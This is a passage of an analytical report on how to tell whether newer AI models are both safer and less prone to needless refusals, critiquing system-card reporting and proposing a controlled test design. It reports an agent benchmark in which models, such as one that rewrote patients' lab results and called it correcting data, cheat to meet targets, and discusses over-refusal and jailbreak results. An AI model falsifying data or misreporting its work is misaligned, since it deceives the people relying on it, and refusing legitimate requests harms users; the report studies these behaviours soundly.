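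For Luna, the smallest GPT-6 model, however, d′ was 3.90 in both generations, so a lower refusal threshold would explain its whole gain on severe requests. On dual-use requests, its d′ fell from 3.74 to 3.50.

OpenAI says that all its GPT-6 models, including Luna, show a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. But it says that some of Luna's higher scores on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) may reflect "a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones". Perhaps Luna refuses less than the GPT-5.6 models but more than the other GPT-6 models. The two rates for each model would show whether this is the case.

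The card also includes results from SecureBio's BioTIER test, which covers the safeguards as well as the model. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and answered 95.3% of the benign ones, compared with 66.2% and 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. d′ hardly changes (2.74 for Sol and 2.63 for Astra), so greater caution alone could explain the difference. These results are weaker evidence about the model, because OpenAI also adjusts its external safeguards between releases, but they are probably more relevant to a biologist using the product.

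This doesn't contradict the chart, because over-refusal can fall overall while rising in one subject. If biology made up a tenth of legitimate requests and the refusal rate for all other requests fell from 2% to 1%, the overall rate would fall from 1.9% to 1.1% despite the rise in biology. The accurate claim would then be that Astra improved on average across subjects, and readers would need the figures for each subject to know where it didn't improve.

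The rise in biology could also be partly due to chance. A change from 1.1% to 2.2% is statistically significant only with at least about 1,000 benign prompts per model, and the card doesn't give the number. OpenAI reports 95% confidence intervals for its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, where Astra beats Sol by 32 to 92 points and the result would be clear without them, but it reports none for the biology table.

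### When one of the two rates is missing

One rate alone gives a ranking rather than a frontier. GPT-5.6 Sol comes last of the six models in the table on severe biology requests but ties for first on benign ones. Using both rates, Astra and GPT-5.6 Luna are on the frontier, and each of the other four models is worse than one of them.

OpenAI used to report both rates together. Its *Safety evaluations hub*, last updated in May 2025, lists two main metrics for disallowed content: not_unsafe, which checks that the model produced nothing unsafe, and not_overrefuse, which checks that it complied with a benign request. OpenAI applied both to a standard test set and a harder one. *GPT-5 sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, used not_unsafe as the primary metric for the new Production Benchmarks. The disallowed-content table in the August 2026 card for GPT-5.6 gives only that metric.

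As a result, the declines in the August table are hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol produced more disallowed sexual content and gore than the model it replaced. If it also refused fewer legitimate requests for love scenes or war stories, users gained something. If not, the change was a loss of safety by OpenAI's standards. Reviewing the earlier July card, the commentator thezvi thought that somewhat more sexual and gory output was probably an improvement. Over-refusal rates would show what users had gained, though they wouldn't settle that disagreement about values.

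The omission matters even more for conversations about mental health. OpenAI scores these by the share of messages that don't violate its policies. thezvi objects that the best violation rate is not zero, because helping someone in danger can require more than the safest possible answer. A model could score 99% by giving every distressed user a hotline number and little else.

The September card improved the reporting by restoring the second rate in its chart, but it introduced another gap. OpenAI trained Astra with a stricter refusal boundary for biology, to be switched on in high-risk situations. It reports a safe completion rate of 97.7% at that setting, but not how many benign requests Astra then refuses. With that figure, readers would have a second operating point for the same model and could begin to trace Astra's frontier.

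Anthropic's recent cards give both rates together but few results by topic, while OpenAI gives results for many categories but mostly only one rate. A purchaser who wants to know whether a new model refuses more questions about a topic such as explosives will often find no answer from either company.

### Which older model to compare with

The choice of baseline can turn a decline into an improvement. In the August card, GPT-5.6 Sol beat the launch version of GPT-5.5 Instant on sexual content but trailed its June update. The same thing happens across the whole table. Sol's average over the eight categories, weighted equally, is 92.2%:

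| Baseline | Baseline's average | Sol's lead, in points | Categories in which Sol scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 90.0% | +2.3 | 5 of 8 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, launch | 86.3% | +5.9 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 94.2% | −2.0 | 2 of 8 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 94.2% | −2.0 | 2 of 8 |

Only two categories give the same answer whichever baseline one picks. Sol always did better on nonviolent crime and always did worse on extremism.

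OpenAI deserves credit for comparing Sol only with the June update in its text and acknowledging the declines on gore and sexual content. It could have used the launch version as the baseline, which would have supported a claim of progress in most categories. It also printed the other three columns, so readers can check how much the choice of baseline affects the results.

Astra's biology results also look different depending on whether they are compared with GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview names Sol, which is the harder baseline to beat on needless refusals, but readers can't check the claim without the numbers behind the chart.

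A baseline can also be too easy to beat because the testers chose the prompts to defeat it. Astra resisted 98.2% of the fixed jailbreak prompts on severe biological risks, while Sol resisted 10.3%. OpenAI explains that it had designed these attacks to beat earlier models, so the gap greatly exaggerates the difference between the two. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which guards against memorised attacks but not against this bias. Testing other earlier models as well would help, as thezvi suggested for a test of factual errors built from GPT-5.5's failures. If a model whose failures were not used to choose the prompts also scores far better than GPT-5.5, the choice of prompts probably explains much of the gap.

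### Choosing among many categories

The August card has 21 scores for Sol's safety across disallowed content, users under 18, images and simulated mental health conversations. Even if Sol and its predecessor were equally safe on all of them, there would be a 41% chance of at least one significant improvement, assuming the tests were independent and OpenAI used the usual 5% threshold for significance. A developer could then report only that improvement in its summary, and every number in it would be accurate.

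OpenAI's summary of the under-18 results is a mild example of selective emphasis. It mentions gains on age-restricted goods (72.5% to 86.5%) and sexual content (96.2% to 97.1%), and says that no differences were statistically significant. It omits the drop in the emotional reliance score from 93.7% to 92.1%, which is larger than the gain on sexual content. But it also omits the largest gain, on eating disorders (63.5% to 80.8%), so the selection doesn't seem intended to make the model look better.

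The 17-point gain was not statistically significant, which suggests that the test was very small. Small tests can also hide declines. The six extremism scores in the disallowed-content table are all 94.3%, 92.5% or 90.6%, which match 50, 49 and 48 passes out of 53. If there were 53 prompts, Sol's drop from 94.3% to 90.6% amounts to two fewer passes, and the score would have had to fall by about 13 points to be statistically significant in a simple comparison of the two shares. A card may therefore describe a new model as "comparable" to the old one only because the test was too small to detect a substantial decline.

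OpenAI similarly writes in the Astra card that Astra performed "on par with or better than" Sol across all safety evaluations. In the cybersecurity table, however, Astra's average safety score on production chats fell from 0.983 to 0.970, while its score on one set of simulated agent tasks rose from 0.985 to 0.997. A developer could emphasize either result, and without margins of error readers can't tell whether either change is meaningful.

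### What audits of system cards can find

Several outside groups compare what developers disclose. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns 28 system cards from nine companies into a set of trading cards, partly to help readers find gaps in the companies' reporting. Nine of the cards are from OpenAI, seven from Anthropic, three from Meta, two each from Google DeepMind, Mistral and Thinking Machines, and one each from xAI, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. Google's two are for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which belong to different product lines. Judging by the models' names, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have successive versions of the same line in the set, so readers can't use it to check whether most of the companies dropped a measure from one generation to the next.

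Other audits add outside test results. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute rates AI companies on safety, and one of its indicators, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), uses scores from Stanford's HELM project. This puts models from Google and Meta on the same scale as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, whatever their own cards contain. These scores are from November 2025, and 1 is the maximum:

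| Model | HarmBench | XSTest | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro would have looked like the best of the four if Google had published only the XSTest result, and the worst if it had published only the HarmBench result. The average of 0.91 isn't much help either, because it combines harmful compliance, needless refusals and social bias into one number, and good results on the easier tests largely offset the 0.65.

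An auditor of disclosure should therefore check more than whether a card reports a refusal test. A card with not_unsafe scores in 20 categories and nothing on benign requests would pass that check, yet it couldn't support a claim of Pareto improvement. The auditor should look for not_unsafe scores and results on benign requests in the same categories, with the number of prompts, and compare each card with the previous one to see which measures have disappeared. Even a thorough audit can't find results that the developer never published, which would take someone with access to them, such as an outside assessor embedded in the company.

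### The developers' case

Developers can reply that their reporting is less selective than these examples suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic re-run older models and so lose some flattering comparisons, and OpenAI warns readers against using scores from earlier cards. They also publish bad news, which a company that wanted to hide every weakness would leave out. The Astra overview states prominently that the model's monitorability has decreased, meaning that its written reasoning is less useful for detecting misbehaviour. The card includes SecureBio's finding that Astra answered fewer benign requests, and its change log records that OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test it had run with the wrong configuration.

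Developers also have evidence that outsiders lack. OpenAI can check a worrying test result against real conversations, as it did when Sol's score on self-harm fell. It may reasonably give less space to a poor result on a difficult test if those conversations don't show the same problem. But readers can't check the conversations either, so they depend even more on the developer's choices about what to report.

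Keeping some information private protects users. OpenAI doesn't publish a fuller internal report on its safeguards because parts of it could help attackers, and if test prompts were published, they could end up in training data. Publishing the rate of needless refusals for each category would carry little of either risk. It would also take little space. Free Systems puts the Astra card at 28,000 words, and the missing figures would fit in one more column of a table that OpenAI already prints.

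## What comparisons on a common test have found

Outside researchers can avoid many of these problems by running older and newer models on one fixed test and publishing all the results. Several groups have done this, but most measured only how the models handle harmful requests. A Pareto improvement also depends on how they handle harmless ones.

### Four multimodal models and their successors

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested four models that accept images as well as text, and later tested four successors with the same prompts. Professional red teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, wrote the 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behavior. Half of the prompts included an image, and the other half made equivalent requests in text alone. Raters who didn't know which model they were judging scored each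 response from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"), and marked which of the responses they scored 1 were flat refusals.

The attack success rate, one of the study's measures of harm, closely matches the share of ratings above 1. It rose for GPT and Claude and fell for Mistral's Pixtral and Alibaba's Qwen. The study's counts of ratings also allow a stricter cut-off:

| Older → newer model | Flat refusals | Rated 2 or higher | Rated 3 or higher |
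|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 62.8% → 0.4% | 19.2% → 26.6% | 15.2% → 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 12.9% → 1.4% | 10.7% → 19.1% | 5.7% → 8.2% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 2.1% → 0.8% | 62.4% → 54.9% | 53.4% → 43.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 31.1% → 40.0% | 38.6% → 33.9% | 30.9% → 26.9% |

Whether GPT got worse depends on how severe a response must be to count as harmful. GPT-5 gave more responses than GPT-4o that raters considered mildly harmful (13.9% of ratings, against 4.0%), but fewer that they considered moderately harmful or worse. The other three families moved in the same direction at both cut-offs.

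The result for GPT also depends on the type of prompt. Attack success rose from 9% to 27% on prompts with images but fell from 30% to 26% on text alone, so a text-only test would have shown a small improvement.

### Why refusals blur the harm scale

This scale gives a 1 to both flat refusals and harmless answers, such as advice on recovering your own account in reply to a question about breaking into someone else's. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the share of ratings that were 1s fell from 80.8% to 73.4%, while the share for harmless responses other than flat refusals rose from 17.9% to 73.0%. Taken alone, the fall in 1s looks like a modest loss of safety, but it doesn't show that flat refusals accounted for most of GPT-4o's 1s and almost none of GPT-5's.

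OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give safe completions, so it may have been much more useful on these prompts. Or it may just have replaced stock refusals with longer, more polite ones that the raters didn't flag. We can't tell which, because nobody rated how helpful the responses were. The change doesn't show up in the mean rating, which was 1.49 for GPT-4o and 1.46 for GPT-5.

Leaving out the flat refusals doesn't solve the problem. Of the remaining ratings, 52% of GPT-4o's and 27% of GPT-5's were above 1. But GPT-4o's remaining responses are mostly to attacks that got past its refusals, while GPT-5's cover nearly all the attacks, including the easy ones.

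Ford and colleagues attribute Claude's low harm scores to frequent refusals, but by their own counts both Claude models flatly refused far less often than GPT-4o or either Qwen model. The study also gives two attack success rates for Claude Sonnet 3.5, below 3% in the main text and 9% in an appendix. The counts of ratings fit the 9% figure much better.

A more serious weakness is that different people seem to have rated the two generations. The first phase had 17 raters and the second had 12, and the analysis counts 29 participants in all. If the second group was quicker to call a response mildly harmful, that could explain part of the rise for GPT and Claude. It couldn't explain the whole rise, because Pixtral and Qwen improved under the same raters. Raters also found the newer GPT model harder to judge. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.94 for GPT-4o's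 responses and only 0.28 for GPT-5's.

All 726 prompts were attacks, so the fall in refusals from GPT-4o to GPT-5 isn't evidence that over-refusal fell. Pixtral Large is both newer and larger than Pixtral 12B, so its improvement may be due more to size than to progress between generations.

### Nine pairs of AI agents

The largest set of direct comparisons between generations concerns agents that break rules without being asked to. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces ODCV-Bench, which has 40 simulated office tasks in which an agent can reach a performance target only by cheating. In one, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial must invite at least 50 a day, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. Minimax-M2.7 rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and described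 this as correcting data.

Each task has two versions, one that orders the agent to hit the target and one that only makes the target attractive. Four language models graded the runs from 0 to 5 for severity, though the four leave out their grades for their own runs. A median score of 3 or more counts as a violation. The researchers ran nine current models and their predecessors on the same tasks:

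| Family | Versions | Violation rate | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% → 62.8% | 1.56 → 2.56 |
| GPT | 5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% → 21.2% | 0.39 → 0.71 |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B → 3.6-27B | 39.2% → 43.8% | 1.76 → 1.67 |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 → 2.6 | 32.5% → 33.8% | 1.47 → 1.34 |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% → 0.0% | 0.07 → 0.01 |
| GLM | 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% → 25.0% | 1.96 → 0.92 |
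| Minimax M | 2 → 2.7 | 42.5% → 35.9% | 1.68 → 1.37 |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max → 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% → 28.8% | 1.49 → 1.18 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% → 43.8% | 2.35 → 1.82 |

Violations fell in five model families and rose in four, but with about 80 runs per model, only the rises for Grok (22.8 points) and GPT (14.9 points, from 5 violations to 17) are clearly larger than chance would explain. Claude Opus went from one violation to none, but its perfect score is still compatible with violations in almost 9% of scenarios.

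The newer models look somewhat better on average severity, which fell by more than chance would explain for GLM, Minimax and Gemini. GLM is the clearest case. Even if every violation by GLM-4.6 had scored 5, violations would account for only 1.52 of its average of 1.96. The rest came from runs below the cut-off, which include negligent ones, so GLM-5.1 probably improved in a way that the violation rate mostly doesn't measure.

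ODCV-Bench doesn't measure excessive caution. In the clinical trial task, an agent commits no violation if it invites the 30 eligible patients and reports the shortfall, or if it stops work as soon as it sees a conflict. Claude Opus 4.7's zero could come from good judgement or from doing too little, and GPT-5.5 may or may not have done more honest work alongside its extra violations. Without a rate for excessive caution, the results can't place any of these models on a frontier between helpfulness and harmlessness.

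*AgentAbstain*, which counts needless stopping as well as wrongful action, found that GPT-5.5 was probably better than GPT-5.4 at telling when to stop. That doesn't contradict the rise in violations since GPT-5.1, because the two comparisons use different older models and mostly different tasks. A more capable agent may also notice loopholes that its predecessor missed, so violations could rise even if the agent is no more willing to cheat.

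Li and colleagues offer the benchmark for comparing versions on the same scenarios, not for estimating how often agents misbehave in real use or explaining which training changes caused a difference.

### The direction depends on the topic

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would write persuasive messages on subjects such as radicalization and child sexual abuse. GPT and Claude models had improved and almost never complied. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any such request even when no one tried to trick it, and the researchers concluded that Gemini had become worse.

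Claude and GPT both improved on persuasion, but Claude became more vulnerable to the attacks Ford and colleagues tested, and GPT became worse on ODCV-Bench. The studies used different versions, and each result may be right for its own topic. A buyer who read only one study could easily draw the wrong conclusion about a whole product line.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* provides a longer series of results. It runs new releases on tests that the company keeps private so that the prompts stay out of training data. It has tested 54 models with attacks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The tracker is a good way to follow resistance to attacks from one release to the next, but its scores count only successful attacks, so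 a developer could improve them by making a model refuse most questions about chemistry.

### Both rates for 21 models

The audit of 21 models by Al Hasan and Biswas measured both over-refusal and harmful compliance. They collected more than 7.1 million responses to four sets of prompts and found almost no correlation between the two errors (r = −0.032, p = 0.89). On OR-Bench, Airavata, a model from India, did poorly on both, refusing 40.70% of the benign prompts and giving unsafe answers to 11.70% of the toxic ones. Falcon3-7B refused 9.47% of the benign prompts and gave no unsafe answers.

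A high refusal rate does not guarantee that a model is safe. But the comparison does not show that developers can reduce one error without increasing the other, because the 21 models differ in size, training data and developer, and some are better than others at recognising harm.

Here is an invented example with three models, using the bell-curve calculation from the start of the report. Each cell gives the share of harmless requests refused and then the share of harmful requests answered. In the last column, each developer has raised the refusal threshold by half a standard deviation:

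| Model | d′ | Balanced setting | More permissive setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 15.9% / 15.9% | 6.7% / 30.9% |
| B | 3 | 6.7% / 6.7% | 2.3% / 15.9% |
| C | 4 | 2.3% / 2.3% | 0.6% / 6.7% |

At the balanced setting, the model with the most needless refusals also answers the most harmful requests, so the two errors are positively correlated across models. But making any one of these models more permissive reduces its needless refusals and increases its harmful answers. When developers choose different thresholds, this trade-off can offset the positive correlation and leave it near zero.

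The correlation is also imprecise. With only 21 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, and a few extreme models such as Airavata can change it substantially. The audit's two graders disagreed considerably about which answers were unsafe, which would make any real correlation look weaker.

The audit's comparisons within a model family, which use ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups, are more relevant to progress between generations. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal rose from 6.62% to 8.61% while unsafe answers stayed below 0.12%, so the newer model was no better on either measure. From Qwen-1.5 to Qwen-2.5, over-refusal stayed low and unsafe answers became slightly rarer, the closest either family came to a Pareto improvement. This slight fall is weak evidence because the graders disagree so much, and all of these are small models from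 2023 and 2024.

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the balance between over-refusal and unsafe answers stays fairly stable within a model family, and that training after the initial stage matters more than size or architecture. With so few generations per family, the differences between families weren't statistically significant (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for unsafe answers).

Average refusal rates also hid large differences between groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of the benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its overall rate. A later version could have a lower average and still refuse these prompts just as often.

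### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

A newer index also covers the leading commercial models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index on December 1, with 56 models. The index combines the company's versions of four public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with a new test of whether models keep refusing under common adversarial techniques.

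Harmful and harmless requests in the index cover the same types of harm, so a model can't make up for refusing every question about explosives by answering easy questions about something else. The final score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, with more weight on refusals.

That weighting suits a buyer who worries most about serious harm, but it means that a higher score isn't necessarily a Pareto improvement. Suppose that refusals get two thirds of the weight:

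| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 96% |
| Harmless requests answered | 98% | 88% |
| Score with two thirds of the weight on refusals | 92.7 | 93.3 |
| Score with equal weights | 94.0 | 92.0 |

The newer model refuses six times as many harmless requests as the older one but still scores higher on the index. The two rates are therefore a better basis for comparing generations than the index, which is a rough guide.

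Artificial Analysis also limited the first version of its index to "near universally condemned harms with no legitimate use". It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. This largely avoids disputes over whether a request is harmful. But many of the hardest choices involve requests with both good and bad uses, and a model could score well on the index without having improved at handling them.

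For its index, Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own endpoints but runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. It does this to simulate what a motivated attacker would face, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out. Score differences between two generations of an open-weight model therefore reflect the models alone. Differences between two proprietary generations may also reflect changes in safeguards, which altered results within weeks in SecureBio's BioTIER tests. If a company released one generation openly and the next only through its own endpoint, the difference in scores would combine the effects of the new model and the added safeguards.

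Artificial Analysis plans to add more nuanced harms and more sophisticated attacks in later versions of its index, so scores from different versions shouldn't be compared. The public prompts may also leak into training data before then.

### Pairs that anyone can check

Readers can compare pairs of models themselves. Stanford's HELM project has run 81 models without a system prompt on the XSTest prompts by Röttger and colleagues. AIMS provides the outcome for each prompt in these runs and in HELM's version of HarmBench.

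For any predecessor and successor in the data, a reader can count the prompts on each test that switched between refused and answered, and in which direction. If all the switches go in one direction, the change is statistically significant at the 5% level only when there are at least six. On XSTest's 250 safe prompts, six switches are a change of 2.4 percentage points. AIMS marks both tests as saturated, so many pairs of recent models probably differ by less than that. The data are therefore more likely to show a large regression than to confirm a small improvement.

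### When only the training changes

Comparing releases can't show why two models differ, because developers usually change the data, size and training methods at once. A controlled experiment can keep most of these fixed.

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model to refuse or comply and another to give safe completions, then asked human reviewers to judge the answers. Safety was about the same, with scores of 0.90 for the safe-completion model and 0.87 for the refusal-trained model. But the safe-completion model had a higher helpfulness win rate, at 0.53 against 0.30.

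If the human ratings are right, this is a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, not just a shift from one to the other. It is stronger evidence than any comparison of releases above, because the difference in training is known. But the prompts were about illicit behavior, so helpfulness here means giving useful, permissible answers to risky requests. A model could improve at that without refusing fewer harmless requests. Safe completion also changes what counts as a good answer, but this is less of a problem here because the human reviewers used their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy.

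In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found that agents became less safe as they became more helpful. The line describing this trend had an R² of 0.77, so it accounts for 77% of the variation. That corresponds to a correlation of about −0.88, compared with −0.03 in the audit of 21 models.

Those two correlations are compatible. Plaut varied the training, so the agents differed mostly in how they balanced helpfulness against avoiding harm, as in the rows of the invented table. The 21 models also differed in how well they recognised harm, which can hide the trade-off. Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiments with system prompts support this explanation, since changing a model's instructions mostly made it more or less cautious.

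Plaut's result is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's. They may differ because a chatbot can give part of an answer, whereas an agent often has to either act or not act. But agents can also take a middle course, such as inviting the 30 eligible patients and reporting the shortfall. The training methods may matter more. OpenAI rewarded answers for being both safe and helpful, and a different reward might have moved Plaut's agents off the line. The R² of 0.77 describes only the methods tested and doesn't rule out a better one.

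Ford and colleagues' ratings give OpenAI's result some outside support. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, flat refusals almost disappeared and harm rated moderate or worse became slightly less common, which is consistent with safe completion working. Safe completion may also have contributed to the increase in mildly harmful responses, because a model that gives partial answers has more chances to include something it shouldn't.

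Violations on ODCV-Bench rose from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, so this finding may not hold for agents. Both models came after OpenAI's switch to safe completion, and nobody in the benchmark asked them to do anything harmful. They had to recognise for themselves that the easiest way to meet the target was wrong, and training on how to answer risky questions may do little to teach that.

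## Designing a comparison that could establish a Pareto improvement

Outside studies have mostly measured only one of the two error rates. Some system cards report both, but the developer writes the prompts, picks the grader and decides what to publish. For instance, Anthropic says in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it ran every evaluation itself except where it names an outside tester. To convince a sceptic, a comparison would have to settle these choices before anyone sees a response. It would also need enough prompts to detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, because recent models' over-refusal rates often differ by no more than that.

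### Stating the claim

The introduction to the same card says that Opus 4.6 has "a lower rate of excessive refusals than other recent Claude models". That is true on Anthropic's harder set of prompts but not on the baseline set. The sentence doesn't specify which requests it covers, so a reader can't tell which result to judge the claim by.

A testable claim specifies the exact model versions, the settings, the population of requests and the size of the change. For example, "Without a system prompt, on English requests about 15 sensitive topics, the newer model refuses fewer harmless requests than the older one, and its rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests is less than 0.2 percentage points higher."

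Who can run the test depends on which conversations the claim covers. Testing a claim about ordinary use requires a random sample of real conversations, which usually only the developer has. Outside experts can write their own prompts to test a claim about difficult requests, but the results are weak evidence of how often users will run into the same problems.

### Fixing the rules in advance

The testers then write down the content policy, the weight of each category, the grading instructions and the statistical analysis. For each rate, they also set a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening that will still count as "no worse".

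The "no worse" half of the claim needs a margin, because no finite test can prove that two rates are exactly equal. But a tester who sets the margin after seeing the results can always make it wide enough to pass. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models' internal activations, reported its analysis with a 7-point margin as exploratory because a reviewer had suggested the margin after the main results were in. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) fixed its 2-point margin before collecting the data and notes that regulators expect the same in drug trials.

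The size of the margin should be justified. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) allowed compressed models to be up to 3 points worse, which is less than the smallest gain from moving up to a larger model (5.2 points). By the same reasoning, a margin for unsafe responses should be well below the gains developers report. Opus 4.8 did 0.55 points better than Opus 4.7 on harmful requests, so a margin of 0.2 points is defensible but 1 point would not be.

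The older model's rate of unsafe responses also matters. If it is 1% of harmful requests, a margin of 0.2 percentage points allows the rate to rise by a fifth, but if it is 0.1%, the same margin allows the rate to triple.

### Writing matched prompts

On Anthropic's harder set, a model could score well by trusting anyone who explained themselves. Matched prompts remove this shortcut. For each situation, the writer produces a harmful and a harmless request alike in topic, length, tone and background. For example, a trainee in a bank's fraud department might ask how banks reverse a fraudulent transfer. In the harmful version, a user who gives the same background asks how to stop a bank from reversing a transfer out of someone else's account.

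Artificial Analysis uses a looser version of the same idea, matching harmful and harmless requests by type of harm. XSTest matches them more closely through small edits, but its contrasts often depend on a pun, and few real requests do.

Matching also gives the tester a third figure, the share of pairs in which the model handled both requests correctly. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores zero. If a newer model scores higher than an older one, it is better at telling harmful requests from similar harmless ones, at least at the setting tested.

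Some requests have no clearly harmless counterpart. Yuan and colleagues sorted prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, and found that their automated classifier tended to label dual-use prompts as malicious. The testers should therefore have several people label each prompt under the fixed policy, and report the disputed prompts as a separate group.

### Keeping the prompts sealed

Someone other than the developer should hold the prompts, so that the developer can't train on them or drop the ones its model fails. The holder can publish a cryptographic hash of the prompts and the analysis plan before the test. A hash is a short code that doesn't reveal the prompts but would change if anyone altered the files, so readers can later confirm that no one did.

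Secret test prompts become less secure as soon as the test runs, because they pass through the developer's servers. An agreement not to store them helps, but the holder of the prompts can't easily check that the developer kept it. It is safer to run both models close together in time and treat the prompts as exposed afterward. The holder can then publish a random tenth of them so that outsiders can judge whether the labels were reasonable.

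### Running both generations

Testers should send each prompt to both models in the same period and under the same settings. The safeguards around a product can change within days, as SecureBio found with Claude Opus 5.5. If testers alternate between the models throughout the run, such a change will affect both.

The test should also cover more than one reasoning setting. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small Qwen model on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked no worse than after training on correct advice alone until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the share rose. The experiment deliberately damaged a small model, so it doesn't show that commercial releases have such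 hidden changes, but a customer who turns reasoning down to save money needs results for both settings.

Kaplan also ran a null test, which compares two sets of answers from one unchanged model, so any difference between them should be due to chance. Kaplan cites an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version disagreed with itself 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Refusals of plainly harmless requests probably vary less, but the testers should measure this before deciding how many prompts to use.

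Asking each prompt several times reduces this noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the questions' difficulty is evenly spread. Collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two thirds in this example, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words), since that changes the behaviour under test. Li and colleagues set it to zero for their agents, which makes results easier to reproduce but less like normal use.

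### Tracing each model's curve

So far, the test yields one pair of rates for each model. Varying the system prompt can produce more pairs, because system prompts mostly make a model more or less willing to refuse. The testers might write five prompts, ranging from "answer unless the request is clearly dangerous" to "decline if you have any doubt", and run both models under each. Each model's curve then connects its points, leaving out any point that another of its points beats on both rates.

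The curve shows whether the older model could have matched the newer one with different instructions. Suppose the older model refuses 0.50% of harmless requests and gives unsafe responses to 1.0% of harmful ones, while the newer model's rates are 0.40% and 1.1%. By the bell-curve calculation, d′ is 4.90 for the older model and 4.94 for the newer one. If the older model's threshold moved until it refused only 0.40% of harmless requests, it would give unsafe responses to about 1.2% of harmful ones, so the developer could have come close to the new model's results by editing a system prompt. This calculation assumes equal bell curves, but a measured curve would show the tradeoff without that assumption.

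Measured curves can also show where two models trade places. In this invented example, the testers have read each model's rate of unsafe responses off its curve at three over-refusal rates:

| Harmless requests refused | Unsafe responses, older model | Unsafe responses, newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Testing only at the middle setting would make the newer model look like a Pareto improvement. But at the strict setting, which a children's service might choose, the newer model gives 50% more unsafe responses than the older one.

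The same instruction may suit one model better than another, so the testers should spend equal effort finding good instructions for each, using prompts that aren't in the test. To save money, they can run the extra settings on a random fifth of the prompts. With 5,000 harmless prompts, a refusal rate of 0.5% has a margin of error of about 0.2 points, which is small enough to reveal only a wide gap between the curves.

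*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* reports how much worse each point on its frontier could get before another point dominated it. This figure is useful because a model's place on the frontier means little if the model would lose it after a rise of 0.02 points in over-refusal.

### Blinding the graders and auditing them

Graders shouldn't know which model wrote a response. Yuan and colleagues removed the models' names and showed human reviewers the two responses in random order. Analysts can work blind too, by calling the models A and B until they finish their calculations.

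Hiding model names removes less bias from automated graders, because they may favour the style of their own model family. If Li and colleagues had let each grader score its own runs, the final classification would have changed for 6 of 318 runs, or 1.9%, though the rankings would have stayed the same. That effect hardly matters when violation rates range from 0% to 63%, but it would be far larger than the difference between 1.0% and 1.1%. The testers should therefore use at least one grader from a company whose models aren't in the test.

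To correct for the grader's errors, human reviewers should read both responses to every prompt where the grader gave the two models different verdicts. These discordant pairs are few and account for the whole measured difference. Reviewers also need to read a random sample of the remaining pairs, where the grader may have missed an unsafe response.

### The decision rule

The newer model passes if it is better on one rate and non-inferior on the other. The testers calculate a 95% confidence interval for the change in each rate from the older model to the newer. The whole interval must lie below zero for the rate that should improve, and below the non-inferiority margin for the other.

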